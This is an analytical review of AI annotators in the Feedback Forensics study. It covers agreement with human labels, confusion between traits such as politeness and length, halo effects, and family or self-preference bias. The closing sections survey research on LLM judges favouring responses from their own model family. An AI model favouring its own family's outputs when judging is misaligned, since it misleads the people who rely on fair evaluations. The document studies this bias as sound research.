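Unanimous voting can only reduce the number of pairs in which the annotator picks a response. That helps on politeness and confidence, where the annotator finds more differences than people do when it votes only once, but hurts on traits that people consider relevant to most pairs. On conciseness, Gemini-2.5-Flash already picked a response too rarely with a single vote. With three votes, it picked one in only about 25 to 30 pairs, compared with more than 80 for the merged human label.

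These effects cancel out over the ten traits, and mean relevance agreement is 0.80 with either method. Findeis and colleagues still write that three votes slightly improve agreement, which was true of the first version's figures (0.78 and 0.81) but not of the revised figures.

The annotator's total score for conciseness barely changed between single-vote runs, yet over a third of its conciseness choices seem to disappear when three votes have to match. Either many individual votes changed while the totals stayed the same, or something besides chance made the three votes differ, such as the prompt, which the toolkit can vary between votes.

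Using one vote was therefore reasonable, and not only because it cost less. For a study of conciseness alone, requiring three unanimous votes from this annotator would be a poor choice even if the extra votes were free.

### What counts as a correct vote

Two people may disagree about politeness because one of them made a mistake. Careless errors tend to average out over a larger panel, so the majority view of ten people would be a better standard than either person's judgment alone. But the two may also interpret "polite" differently. For example, one may count thank-yous as politeness while the other doesn't. A larger panel would show which interpretation is more common, but not that the other is wrong. Two labellers are too few to tell whether a disagreement comes from a mistake or from different interpretations.

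In 22 pairs, one person saw a difference in politeness and the other did not. An annotator can agree with the first person by making the same choice, or with the second by voting None, but the merging rule counts only the first person's choice as correct. If the rule had required both people to find politeness relevant, only two or three pairs would have counted as relevant. Relevance agreement for Gemini-2.5-Flash with one vote would then have fallen from 0.74 to between about 0.5 and 0.7, with the same votes from the model and the people.

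A fairer question is whether the annotator agrees with each person as well as the two people agree with each other. Findeis and colleagues report the comparison with each person only for Gemini-2.5-Flash with three votes. These are the figures for relevance:

| Trait | The two people | Gemini-2.5-Flash and one person | Gemini-2.5-Flash and the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| is more verbose | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
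| is more polite | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| is more factually correct | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| is more concise | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.48 |

On verbosity and politeness, the annotator agrees with the human labellers about as well as a third person would. It falls somewhat short of that standard on factual correctness and far short on conciseness. On the remaining six traits, its agreement is close to or above the human figure. The annotator does better here than in the comparison with fixed answers, but this standard is lower. On politeness, even an annotator that always votes None meets it, and scores higher than Gemini-2.5-Flash.

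When both picked a response, the annotator agreed with the two people on 93% and 99% of pairs for verbosity, and on 95% and 100% for conciseness. The two people agreed with each other on 89% of pairs for each trait. These figures don't show that the annotator judges the traits better than a person, because a hard pair could be left out of its results if its three votes split, whereas the people's agreement rate included every pair where both picked a response.

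The result can also depend heavily on who does the labelling. On "makes more confident statements", choice agreement was 0.61 with one person and 0.88 with the other. A study that used only one of them would have rated the AI annotator as either barely better than chance or good on this trait, depending on which person it used. This is a reason to use more than one labeller, and preferably more than two.

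More labellers would not solve the shortage of relevant pairs. The two people both found a difference in politeness in at most 3 of 101 random pairs. At that rate, they would have to label more than 3,000 pairs to get 100 on which both picked a response. They could label fewer if they were given only pairs in which at least one of several AI annotators sees a difference. That sample could test whether the annotators pick the same response as people, but not how often they miss a difference that people notice.

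### Enthusiasm and newer annotators

This study does not validate votes on enthusiasm. Its ten traits also leave out friendliness, empathy and emotion, which might have served as rough substitutes. Politeness is the closest of the ten, but an annotator could judge politeness well and still mistake exclamation marks for enthusiasm.

A comparable test of enthusiasm would need more pairs. Gemini-2.5-Flash found a difference in enthusiasm in 18% of the Arena conversations, so if people did so equally often, 101 random pairs would contain about 18 useful ones. Measuring a choice agreement of around 0.9 to within six percentage points takes roughly 100 useful pairs, or about 560 random ones. Two people labelling 560 pairs for one trait would make about half as many judgements as the ten-trait study required.

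The human labels and the original AI votes are public in rdnfn's dataset, so other researchers can merge the labels differently or recalculate the scores. The Feedback Forensics web app also contains newer annotations of the same 101 pairs, dated 9 November 2026. They come from six models: gpt-6-luna, claude-haiku-5.5, deepseek-v4.1-flash and three versions of Gemini (3.8-flash, 3.5-flash-lite and 2.5-flash). Each model judged each pair twice, once with the responses in each order, and a further set of annotations keeps only the choices that stayed the same in both orders.

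Unlike the published tables, these data let readers compare how well all six models match the human labels when each casts a single vote, the setup that most of the project's experiments use. Readers can also compare the two orders to calculate how often position changes a vote on politeness or conciseness specifically. Each model voted on all 40 traits, but the app includes only the ten with human labels, so the newer annotations do not cover enthusiasm.

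## Whether an annotator keeps one trait apart from another

An AI annotator can match people's votes on politeness without judging politeness. If the more polite response in most pairs is also the longer one, an annotator that always votes for the longer response will look accurate. But it will wrongly pick a long-winded, rude model as more polite than a brief, courteous one.

Sometimes the question is at fault, not the annotator. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes a study meant to measure how often cooperating AI agents assert falsehoods. Its annotator counted every statement incompatible with the facts, including an agent's report of a teammate's error. Labels from three capable models reproduced the mistake when scored the same way, so a better annotator would not have fixed it.

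### Verbosity and conciseness as a test

The near-opposites "is more verbose" and "is more concise" can be used to test an annotator without extra labels. If they were exact opposites, a model's two scores would be the same size with opposite signs, and the annotator would pick a side equally often for both. On the Chatbot Arena data, Gemini-2.5-Flash picked a side in 96% of pairs for "more verbose" but 47% for "more concise" (the traits' relevance). In at least 49% of pairs, then, it found one response more verbose without finding the other more concise.

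Findeis and colleagues had a second annotator, Claude-Haiku-4.5, vote on the same comparisons with GPT-4o. These are the strengths for six of the ten models:

| Model | Verbose, Gemini annotator | Concise, Gemini annotator | Verbose, Claude annotator | Concise, Claude annotator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 0.74 | −0.45 | 0.75 | −0.76 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 0.59 | −0.27 | 0.54 | −0.60 |
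| Gemini-3-Pro | 0.38 | −0.19 | 0.43 | −0.51 |
| Claude-3.7-Sonnet | −0.26 | 0.17 | −0.28 | 0.26 |
| GPT-5.3-Chat | −0.58 | 0.49 | −0.68 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.1-Chat | −0.85 | 0.79 | −0.85 | 0.84 |

The Claude annotator's conciseness and verbosity scores are nearly opposite, adding up to within 0.10 of zero for all ten models. The Gemini annotator's scores do the same for the seven Claude and GPT models, but for the three Gemini models they add up to between 0.19 and 0.32. Both annotators give the Gemini models similar verbosity scores, so the larger sums come from the votes on conciseness.

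One reading is that Gemini-2.5-Flash judges verbosity and conciseness inconsistently. It may always call the longer response more verbose, but call the shorter one more concise only when it is very short. GPT-5.1-Chat's responses would often be short enough. When GPT-4o's response is long and Gemini-2.5-Pro's is even longer, the annotator would vote None on conciseness.

Alternatively, "concise" may mean more than "short". A long response with no wasted words can be concise, so a model could be much wordier than GPT-4o but only somewhat less concise. In that case, the Gemini annotator's −0.45 could be right, and the Claude annotator's mirror-image scores would show that it had judged both traits by length alone.

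The available evidence mostly supports the first reading. The two human labellers found the two traits relevant about equally often and nearly always agreed with Gemini-2.5-Flash's choices on conciseness, so the annotator is unusual in how often it votes None.

People's preferences also suggest that votes for conciseness reflect length rather than a lack of padding. If the votes picked out responses without padding, people should object to those responses less than to short ones in general. But kappa between people's choices and the annotator's votes is −0.20 for conciseness and 0.16 for verbosity on the Arena data, −0.29 and 0.27 on PRISM, and −0.44 and 0.35 on MultiPref. People therefore reject the "more concise" response slightly more consistently than they choose the "more verbose" one. An annotator that votes on conciseness only when the difference in length is large would produce this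 pattern.

This evidence is inconclusive, because the two people may also have treated "concise" as a synonym for "short". Checking the published votes pair by pair would be a closer test. If the annotator only has a higher threshold for conciseness, its None votes should be most common where the word counts are close. But if it distinguishes using few words from wasting few words, the same response should sometimes win on both verbosity and conciseness, by being longer but wasting fewer words.

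### Traits that win together

Findeis and colleagues also compared traits on the Arena data. For any two traits, they calculated Cohen's kappa between the annotator's votes, using only the response pairs where it chose one response over the other on both traits. They also report the relevance overlap, which is the number of response pairs where both traits applied divided by the number where at least one did.

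Many results are as expected. For example, conciseness is opposed to verbosity, and an avoidant tone goes with refusing to answer. But a kappa that looks right can describe only a minority of the pairs. Verbosity has a relevance of 96% and conciseness 47%, so their overlap must be between 0.43 and 0.49, and even a perfect kappa of −1 would describe fewer than half of the pairs.

Factual correctness is a harder case. Findeis and colleagues warn that the annotator's biases may exaggerate its links with formatting, verbosity, examples and confidence. A stronger model may write responses that are both longer and more accurate, but an annotator that cannot check a fact may also judge correctness by length and formatting. Either would produce the same correlation. The annotator agrees only weakly with people on factual correctness, which is a reason to suspect that it relies partly on length and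 formatting.

Scores for individual models show whether the annotator can pull traits apart. These are Gemini-2.5-Flash's scores relative to GPT-4o:

| Model | Verbose | Polite | Friendlier | Compliments the user | Enthusiastic | Emojis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 0.74 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.36 | −0.03 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 0.38 | −0.18 | −0.10 | −0.03 | 0.01 | −0.02 |
| GPT-5-Chat | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
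| GPT-5.3-Chat | −0.58 | −0.23 | 0.14 | 0.00 | −0.05 | 0.05 |

Gemini-3-Pro is wordier than GPT-4o but scores lower on politeness, so the annotator can't be judging politeness by length alone. It can't be judging enthusiasm by emojis alone either, since Gemini-2.5-Pro scores much higher on enthusiasm than GPT-4o while using slightly fewer of them. Length could still decide some close votes without showing up in these totals.

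Politeness, friendliness and compliments are harder to separate. From Gemini-2.5-Pro to Gemini-3-Pro, all three scores fall by about 0.6. The later model may really be less polite, friendly and complimentary, or the annotator may count compliments as politeness. The annotator does distinguish friendliness from politeness, because it rates GPT-5.3-Chat as friendlier than GPT-4o but less polite. No model in the data gives many more compliments than GPT-4o while being equally polite, so we can't tell from these scores whether compliments affect the politeness votes.

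A weaker annotator gives a more worrying result for factual correctness. GPT-4o-mini judged three models against GPT-4o on 333 pairs each:

| Model | Verbose | Factually correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Chat | −0.26 | −0.17 |
| Claude-Opus-4.7 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 0.42 | 0.18 |

GPT-4o-mini rated GPT-5.3-Chat as less factually correct than the much older GPT-4o. Gemini-2.5-Flash and Claude-Haiku-4.5, using the full set of prompts, gave GPT-5.3-Chat small positive scores of 0.04 and 0.16. GPT-4o-mini may have rated answers as less accurate because they were short, but three models are too few to establish that.

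### Experiments on confused criteria

Most of the relevant experiments test judgements of quality rather than style. In *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) noticed that GPT-3.5's scores for different qualities of a summary were much more alike than people's. They then designed 18 kinds of edit, each meant to damage only one aspect of a text. GPT-4 applied every edit to 1,000 texts, and people checked a sample to see which criteria each edit should affect. GPT-3.5 scored the texts before and after editing on 11 criteria, including overall quality.

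| Edit | Average fall on the intended criterion | Average fall on an unrelated criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Adding spelling mistakes | 3.65 for grammaticality | 1.30 for simplicity |
| Changing a fact so that it conflicts with the source | 3.68 for non-contradiction | 2.78 for grammaticality |
| Putting sentences in a different order | 0.15 for coherence | 0.17 for grammaticality |

Changing a fact in a text lowered its grammar score by 2.78 points, although its grammar was as good as before. Reordering the sentences barely affected the coherence score. GPT-4 was better than GPT-3.5 at detecting the intended flaws but worse at ignoring them when it scored unrelated criteria.

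Explicitly telling the models to judge only by the given criterion brought slight and unstable improvements. Scores for different criteria were also more alike when the definitions were less detailed, which is a concern for principles as short as "is more polite". However, these models are old and scored each text separately. In a pairwise vote, confusing one trait with another would cause the most errors when the two responses were close on the named trait.

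Later work on quality found related problems. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) summarises a paper by Feuer and colleagues as finding that annotators give some criteria more weight than others and score them inconsistently. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) describes a measure called schematic adherence, which tests how well an annotator's scores on separate criteria predict its overall verdict. In its simplest form, the prediction is

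o_i = β_0 + Σ_j β_j f_ij + ε_i

where o_i is the overall verdict on item i, f_ij is its score on criterion j, the β values are weights, and ε_i is what the scores fail to explain. A second version adds squares and products of the scores, and the measure is the higher R² of the two, that is, the larger share of variance explained. The paper cites values from 0.10 for DeepSeek-R1-32B to 0.74 for GPT-4o-mini.

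A low value means the verdict depends on something besides the listed criteria or is partly random. A high value can also be a bad sign, because if one general impression determined every score, the scores would predict the verdict perfectly even though the annotator had not judged any criterion separately.

An annotator's opinion of one trait can affect its judgment of another. Psychologists call this the halo effect, which Edward Thorndike described in people's ratings in 1920. To avoid it, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) has language models judge one criterion at a time in its main runs. Feedback Forensics asks about several traits in one request, a practice that *Multi-Crit* found lowers accuracy.

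People's ratings also show halo effects, so a correlation between an annotator's votes on two traits is not necessarily excessive. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) collected over 100,000 scores of student essays from language models. A first comparison suggested that the models' halo effects were at least as strong as those of trained people, but the two groups used different scoring instruments. On matched instruments, no model had a stronger halo effect than the human rater with the stronger one, and the paper leaves open whether models are more prone to the effect than people. To judge whether Gemini-2.5-Flash links correctness and length too closely, a researcher would need people's votes on both traits for the same pairs. The existing human labels include at most 19 pairs with a choice on correctness, which is too few.

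A larger model may not be better at keeping traits apart. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) reports that Li and colleagues found larger reasoning models more prone to entangling criteria. However, *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) reports that small models with a detailed marking scheme graded exam answers much as expensive ones did and showed no length bias. Without the scheme, the models' scores rose and diverged. The official answer accounted for nearly all of the scheme's effect, though, and an annotator judging politeness has no official answer to use.

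### Counting words and emojis

A short script can compare the lengths of two responses without an AI annotator. Word counts for all 4,971 comparisons with GPT-4o would show how often the response judged "more verbose" is the longer one, and how large the difference has to be before Gemini-2.5-Flash votes on conciseness, but not whether the extra words were useful.

To test whether length is driving the politeness votes, one could recalculate Gemini-2.5-Pro's politeness score of 0.47 using only pairs of responses whose lengths differ by less than 10%. If the score stayed about the same, length would not be the explanation. If it fell, the cause would be unclear, because courteous phrases add length, so responses of similar length may also differ less in politeness.

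The same method works for emojis and enthusiasm. Gemini-2.5-Flash found a difference in emoji use in only 2% of the Arena conversations but a difference in enthusiasm in 18%, so emojis can explain only a small part of the enthusiasm votes there. Exclamation marks could explain more. They are not among the 40 traits, but a script can count them, along with phrases such as "thank you" and "please".

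In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) predicted judgements of quality from the surface form of the responses alone. Their simple predictors reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels in five public datasets, including 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench. An annotator could therefore agree with people more often than chance by reacting only to form.

Trying to remove such a shortcut can create another. RewardBench, a benchmark for models that score responses, limits the length of the preferred responses so that longer ones don't have an advantage. According to Chen and colleagues, this reversed the bias, making the shorter response the correct choice in 59.7% of pairs.

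A similar predictor for enthusiasm could use length, emojis and exclamation marks. If an AI annotator matched people's choices no better than this predictor did, its agreement with people would not be evidence that it recognises enthusiasm in any other form. But the annotator could still be right even if the predictor did well, because people do express enthusiasm with exclamation marks.

### Changing one trait at a time

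Edited pairs give more control. Consider two answers to someone who thinks a museum closes at eight: "Wrong, it closes at six" and "Sorry, it closes at six". The second is more polite, but both have the same word count, facts and formatting. If an annotator reliably picks the second when asked which is more polite, length and formatting cannot be the reason.

Chen and colleagues use edits to measure two properties:

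invariance S = probability that the verdict stays the same after an edit that should not change it

sensitivity R = probability that the verdict changes after an edit that should change it

Neither invariance nor sensitivity is enough alone, because an annotator can get perfect invariance by never changing its verdict, or perfect sensitivity by changing it after every edit. Chen and colleagues tested seven annotators on whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence, with people deciding which edits should change the verdict. At settings where invariance was at least 0.90, it averaged 0.945, but sensitivity was 0.319. The annotators ignored most irrelevant edits but also missed about two thirds of the relevant ones.

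That experiment did not test tone, and the right result for an edit depends on the trait. Chen and colleagues point out that a change of register, such as making a text more formal, should not affect a verdict on whether a claim fits its evidence but should affect a verdict on tone. A test for Feedback Forensics could compare edited responses with the originals and expect these results:

| Edit | "is more polite" | "is more enthusiastic" | "is more concise" |
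|---|---|---|---|
| Replace blunt wording with courteous wording of equal length | edited response | no difference | no difference |
| Express more interest in the subject at equal length | no difference | edited response | no difference |
| Add empty filler | no difference | no difference | original |
| Add useful facts | no difference | no difference | original if "concise" means short, otherwise unclear |
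| Add exclamation marks | no difference | people may disagree | no difference |

The rows on filler and facts would also help show which of the two readings of "concise" the annotator applies. If it penalises both additions equally when they have the same length, it is judging only shortness, whereas a larger penalty for filler means it is judging economy as well.

The existing score could also work here, with the edited responses treated as the target model's and the originals as the reference model's. Strength should be high where an edit changes the trait and near 0 elsewhere, unless an irrelevant edit influences the annotator's vote when the responses tie on the trait and the prompt still forces a choice.

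Changing only one trait in an answer is hard. "Sorry" makes the museum answer more polite, but some readers will also find it friendlier or more empathetic, so people have to check the edits. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, the human checkers' judgements matched the intended effects in at most 94.4% of cases, even with detailed definitions. Enthusiasm is even harder, because removing every exclamation mark and warm adjective may remove much of the enthusiasm itself.

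A language model asked to make a response more polite may add "please" and "thank you" every time, and an annotator that recognises only those words would then pass the test. Even well-made edits are easier to judge than real pairs. A Claude response and a GPT-4o response can differ only slightly in politeness while also differing in length, formatting, warmth and content, so these other differences are more likely to determine the annotator's vote.

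## What changes when a different AI annotator is used

Gemini-2.5-Flash, the annotator that produced most of the scores so far, compared ten models with GPT-4o. Google makes the annotator and three of those ten models. If Gemini-2.5-Flash favours responses from its own family, those three may look more polite than they are. Its scores could also differ from other annotators' scores for unrelated reasons. Repeating the comparisons with another company's model as the annotator shows how much the scores depend on the choice of annotator.

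### The same pairs, judged twice

Findeis and colleagues had Claude-Haiku-4.5, an Anthropic model, vote on all 40 traits for the same 500 prompts and 4,971 pairs. Each annotator produced 400 scores, one for each model on each trait.

None of the annotators is an OpenAI model, because GPT-4o is the reference model in every pair. An OpenAI annotator that favoured its own family would favour GPT-4o over every Claude and Gemini model, which would lower their politeness scores, but in a pair with GPT-5-Chat both models would be from OpenAI. Nobody could then tell a bias for or against the tested model from a bias towards the reference model. Gemini-2.5-Flash and Claude-Haiku-4.5 are unrelated to GPT-4o and to the three GPT models among the ten tested.

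These are the strengths of "is more polite" relative to GPT-4o. The gap is the Gemini annotator's score minus the Claude annotator's.

| Model | Gemini-2.5-Flash | Claude-Haiku-4.5 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Chat | 0.18 | −0.15 | 0.33 |
| GPT-5.1-Chat | −0.28 | −0.51 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.3-Chat | −0.23 | −0.57 | 0.34 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 0.47 | −0.22 | 0.69 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | −0.18 | −0.42 | 0.24 |
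| Gemini-3.1-Pro | −0.07 | −0.34 | 0.27 |
| Claude-3.7-Sonnet | −0.22 | −0.24 | 0.02 |
| Claude-Sonnet-4 | −0.10 | −0.21 | 0.11 |
| Claude-Sonnet-4.5 | −0.23 | −0.37 | 0.14 |
| Claude-Opus-4.7 | −0.15 | −0.36 | 0.21 |

Claude-Haiku-4.5 gave all ten models lower scores than Gemini-2.5-Flash did, and rated each of them less polite than GPT-4o. These results alone are not evidence of family bias, because the GPT models were scored lower too.

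### The family contrast

To isolate the part that depends on family, Findeis and colleagues compare the gaps:

family contrast = mean gap for the family − mean gap for the GPT models

For politeness, the mean gap is 0.30 for the GPT models, 0.40 for the Gemini models and 0.12 for the Claude models:

Gemini contrast = 0.40 − 0.30 = +0.10

Claude contrast = 0.12 − 0.30 = −0.18

The Gemini contrast is positive and the Claude contrast is negative, as they would be if Gemini-2.5-Flash gave higher scores to Gemini models and Claude-Haiku-4.5 gave higher scores to Claude models. The higher scores would widen the Gemini models' gaps and narrow the Claude models' gaps.

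A difference between annotators that shifts all scores equally doesn't affect the contrasts. If Claude-Haiku-4.5 scored every model 0.30 lower on politeness, all three mean gaps would rise by 0.30 and both contrasts would stay the same. The contrasts change when a difference affects one model family more than another, and favouritism is only one possible cause of that.

A difference in scale also remains. Suppose neither annotator has any family bias, but the Gemini annotator's scores are always k times the Claude annotator's. The contrast is then

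(k − 1) × (family's mean score − GPT models' mean score),

with both means taken from the Claude annotator. This is zero only if k is 1 or the families really do score the same on the trait.

The largest contrast in the experiment, +0.54 for the Gemini models on "provides conclusions without full reasoning", looks like a case of this. Gemini-2.5-Flash gave all ten models scores between −0.01 and 0.05, so k is close to 0. Claude-Haiku-4.5 gave scores from −0.46 to 0.58, with a mean of −0.35 for the Gemini models and 0.21 for the GPT models. That difference of 0.56 accounts for essentially the whole contrast. Because the trait is a fault, Claude-Haiku-4.5 judged the Gemini models more favourably than Gemini-2.5-Flash did.

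Each contrast also depends on only a few models. Without Gemini-2.5-Pro, the Gemini contrast for politeness would be slightly negative. The Claude contrast is more consistent because all four Claude gaps are smaller than any of the GPT gaps.

### Why the average contrast is misleading

Averaged over the 40 traits, the Gemini contrast is +0.025 and the Claude contrast is −0.016. Both have the sign that own-family bias would produce, but they are tiny compared with the scores, which range from −0.85 to 0.84.

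But the averages are small mainly because large positive and negative contrasts cancel out. For the Gemini models, for example, the contrast is +0.39 on "makes more confident statements" and −0.39 on "more actively engages with the user". The mean absolute contrast is 0.11 for Gemini and 0.07 for Claude. After correction for 80 tests, 17 of the 40 Gemini contrasts and 13 of the 40 Claude contrasts are significant.

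The average would be a poor test of favouritism even if the individual contrasts were small, because the traits include both merits and faults, and some are near-opposites. An annotator that favoured models from its own family would presumably score them higher on politeness and lower on "has a more avoidant tone", and the two effects would offset each other in the average.

### What both annotators agree on

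Findeis and colleagues also ranked the ten models on each trait under each annotator. The median Spearman correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means an identical order, was 0.830. Even when they resampled a single annotator's votes, the correlation reached only 0.927, so changing the annotator disturbs the order of the models only somewhat more than chance does. The median excludes one trait, "is more offensive", because Gemini-2.5-Flash found no pair to which it applied.

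The median conceals differences between traits. The correlations in this table are calculated from the published scores, which are rounded to two decimals.

| Trait | Gemini contrast | Claude contrast | Correlation between the two rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| is more concise | +0.35 | +0.01 | 0.99 |
| uses a more enthusiastic tone | +0.02 | +0.06 | 0.89 |
| is more polite | +0.10 | −0.18 | 0.80 |
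| uses more casual language | +0.26 | +0.19 | 0.41 |

On conciseness, the annotators put the ten models in almost the same order, despite a large disagreement about how far the Gemini models are from GPT-4o. They probably disagree because Gemini-2.5-Flash so often votes None on that trait.

The annotators also gave the same sign to 95.5% of the scores that were significant under both, but that figure leaves out scores that only one annotator found significant. With the stricter thresholds in the tables for each family, the annotators led to the same conclusion (no significant difference, or a significant one in the same direction) on 78.1% of scores for the Claude models, 78.3% for the GPT models and 68.3% for the Gemini models. These percentages imply that about 99 of the 400 conclusions changed with the annotator. In seven of those cases, the annotators found significant differences in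 opposite directions, and in the other 92 or so, only one annotator found a significant difference.

A reader can therefore be fairly confident that a second annotator won't reverse a significant result, but much less confident that it will confirm one.

### Where the conclusions change

The biggest reversal is for Gemini-2.5-Pro. Gemini-2.5-Flash rated it much more polite than GPT-4o (0.47), while Claude-Haiku-4.5 rated it less polite (−0.22). Each score is an average of votes of 1, 0 or −1, so the two annotators can differ by at most 2 on any pair. The difference of 0.69 therefore means that they voted differently on at least 35% of the pairs, or about 170.

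The gap between two tested models also changes with the annotator. Gemini-2.5-Pro scores 0.57 higher on politeness than Claude-Sonnet-4 when Gemini-2.5-Flash is the annotator, but the two score almost the same when Claude-Haiku-4.5 is. Gemini-2.5-Pro stays ahead of GPT-5.3-Chat with both annotators, but its lead falls from 0.70 with Gemini-2.5-Flash to 0.35 with Claude-Haiku-4.5.

On casual language, the annotators disagree most about GPT-5.1-Chat, a model related to neither of them, which scored 0.03 with the Gemini annotator and 0.63 with the Claude annotator. Both rated it less formal than GPT-4o (−0.39 and −0.67 respectively), so the Claude annotator seems to treat "casual" as the opposite of "formal", while the Gemini annotator seems to require something more. An earlier version of the paper's main chart of models over time included casual language. Findeis and colleagues disclose that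 they replaced it with "includes more ethical considerations", on which the annotators agree better. Agreement on the traits now in the chart is therefore better than a reader should expect for a trait chosen at random.

Enthusiasm is a milder case:

| Model | Enthusiasm, Gemini annotator | Enthusiasm, Claude annotator |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Chat | 0.11 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5.3-Chat | −0.05 | 0.17 |
| GPT-5.1-Chat | −0.14 | −0.20 |
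| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| Claude-Sonnet-4.5 | 0.02 | 0.20 |

The order of the three GPT models is the same under both annotators, but whether GPT-5.3-Chat is more enthusiastic than GPT-4o depends on the annotator. For all ten models, the Claude annotator's score is further from zero than the other annotator's. This is probably because the Claude annotator finds a difference in enthusiasm in more pairs, and a trait's strength cannot exceed its relevance. Model family seems to have little effect on the scores, since both contrasts are small and the Claude contrast has the opposite sign from what own-family bias would produce.

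### Self-preference or a different reading

Findeis and colleagues offer two explanations for the family contrasts. An annotator may prefer responses from its own model family, which researchers call self-preference or family bias. Alternatively, the two annotators may interpret a trait differently, in a way that happens to match one family's style.

Gemini-2.5-Pro's politeness score fits two explanations. The first is that Gemini-2.5-Flash may count compliments as politeness while Claude-Haiku-4.5 does not. Both annotators found that Gemini-2.5-Pro compliments the user far more often than GPT-4o does (0.55 and 0.49), so their politeness scores should then differ most for this model. The second is that Gemini-2.5-Flash could have favoured a model from its own family.

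Compliments can't fully explain why the annotators disagree about politeness. GPT-5.3-Chat compliments users about as often as GPT-4o does, yet the annotators' politeness scores for it differ by 0.34. Formality may also matter. Claude-Haiku-4.5 rated all ten models as less formal than GPT-4o, and may treat informal language as less polite.

The experiment can't separate the two explanations because it doesn't establish which response is more polite, and changing the annotator changes both its model family and how it interprets "polite". Human labels would only partly solve this. If people agreed with Claude-Haiku-4.5 on most of the disputed pairs, Gemini-2.5-Flash would be wrong about Gemini-2.5-Pro, but the reason could still be that it favors responses with compliments, whichever model wrote them.

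A more direct test would state in the principle whether compliments count as polite. If the gap for Gemini-2.5-Pro then shrank to the size of the others, the more likely cause would be that the annotators interpret "polite" differently. Researchers could also have GPT-5-Chat imitate Gemini-2.5-Pro's compliments, to see whether Gemini-2.5-Flash judges a model from another family more polite for giving them.

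### Measuring self-preference when quality differs

Research on self-preference is mostly about judgements of which response is better. The main difficulty there is that an annotator may prefer its own responses because they really are better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) addresses this by comparing an annotator's scores for its own responses with independent "gold" judgements of the same responses. Several newer studies use other controls, and their estimates of self-preference vary widely.

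Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, use a design much like the family contrast. Annotators from four open-weight families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) compared responses from every pair of families in both orders, for 9,312 judgements in total. No annotator judged its own responses, only those of a relative. The study models the share of support that annotator family j gives to candidate family c as

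P(j, c) = μ + a_j + b_c + γ_jc

where μ is the overall mean, a_j is the annotator's general tendency, b_c is the candidate's general strength, and γ_jc is what is specific to that combination. A simple way to look for bias is to check whether an annotator supports its own family more than it supports the others. With four families, this gives

(4/3) × (b_f + γ_ff),

so a strong family looks biased merely because its responses are good. By this measure, Qwen had a bias of 0.160 and Yi had almost none (−0.004). Awuni and colleagues instead hold the candidate family fixed and compare annotators, which leaves (4/3) × γ_ff. Qwen's responses received a support of 0.620 from the Qwen annotator and 0.544 on average from the other three, and the corresponding figures for Yi were 0.497 and 0.421. Both families therefore have the same lift of 0.076. All four lifts were positive, between 0.034 and 0.084,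 with an overall value of 0.067.

Strength counts a win as 1 and a loss as −1, while support counts them as 1 and 0, so a change of 0.067 in support corresponds to about 0.13 in strength. That is close to the typical size of a family contrast on a single trait, which suggests that family bias could be large enough to produce many of the contrasts. The comparison is rough because one study measured overall preference and the other measured traits.

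The lift appears to be partly associated with how predictable the text is to the annotator. Annotators could predict text from their own family more easily, and when Awuni and colleagues added this predictability to a statistical model of the annotators' choices, the coefficient for belonging to the same family fell by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116. They do not claim that predictability causes the preference. If it does, an annotator could favour models from its own family without recognising them, because it favours text that resembles its own. Quality does not appear to explain the lift, since adding human verdicts to the model, on pairs that people had also judged, changed the coefficient only from 0.370 to 0.382.

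Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, come closer to trait measurement. They collected 5,364 responses from nine models, and three trained people rated each response on six dimensions, including conciseness. The same nine models then rated the responses too. The regression is

annotator's score = α + δ_j + β_j × human score + γ_j × own + λ_F × family + η_d + error

where "own" is 1 if the annotator wrote the response and "family" is 1 if a relative did. The term δ_j captures how lenient annotator j is, and η_d adjusts for the dimension. The slope β_j captures how strongly the annotator's scores follow the human ones, which deals with the difference in scale that the family contrast leaves in. Self-bias is whatever remains in γ_j, and family bias is whatever remains in λ_F.

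GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own responses and those of related models higher than the human ratings justified. Two older Claude models showed almost no self-bias, and Llama 3 8B rated its own responses too low. These estimates pool all six dimensions, so they aren't specific to conciseness. The instructions defined conciseness as focus "without irrelevant content" rather than as shortness. The human ratings are also an imperfect control, since Krippendorff's alpha averaged only 0.28, though all three people gave the same rating 81% of the time.

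### How much of it is ordinary error

An annotator can vote for its own bad answer because it can't tell that the answer is bad. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, test for this by replacing the annotator's own inferior answer with an equally inferior one from another model. Their measure for each prompt x is

Δs(x) = s(own answer against reference) − s(other model's answer against reference)

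where s is the probability that the annotator votes for the first answer. In both comparisons the reference answer is the better one. If Δs is zero, the annotator makes the same mistake whoever wrote the answer.

Over 37,448 pairs, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference exceeded the baseline, which is how often a judge votes for other models' inferior answers. This excess varied widely between judges. On AlpacaEval, Llama-3.1-8B had a 39.1% average probability of voting for its own inferior answers, 6.8 percentage points higher than for other models' inferior answers. For Gemma-2-9B, the probability was 43.5% and the difference was 22.9 points. GPT-4, judging news summaries from the XSUM dataset, was more likely to choose another model's inferior summary than an inferior one of its own.

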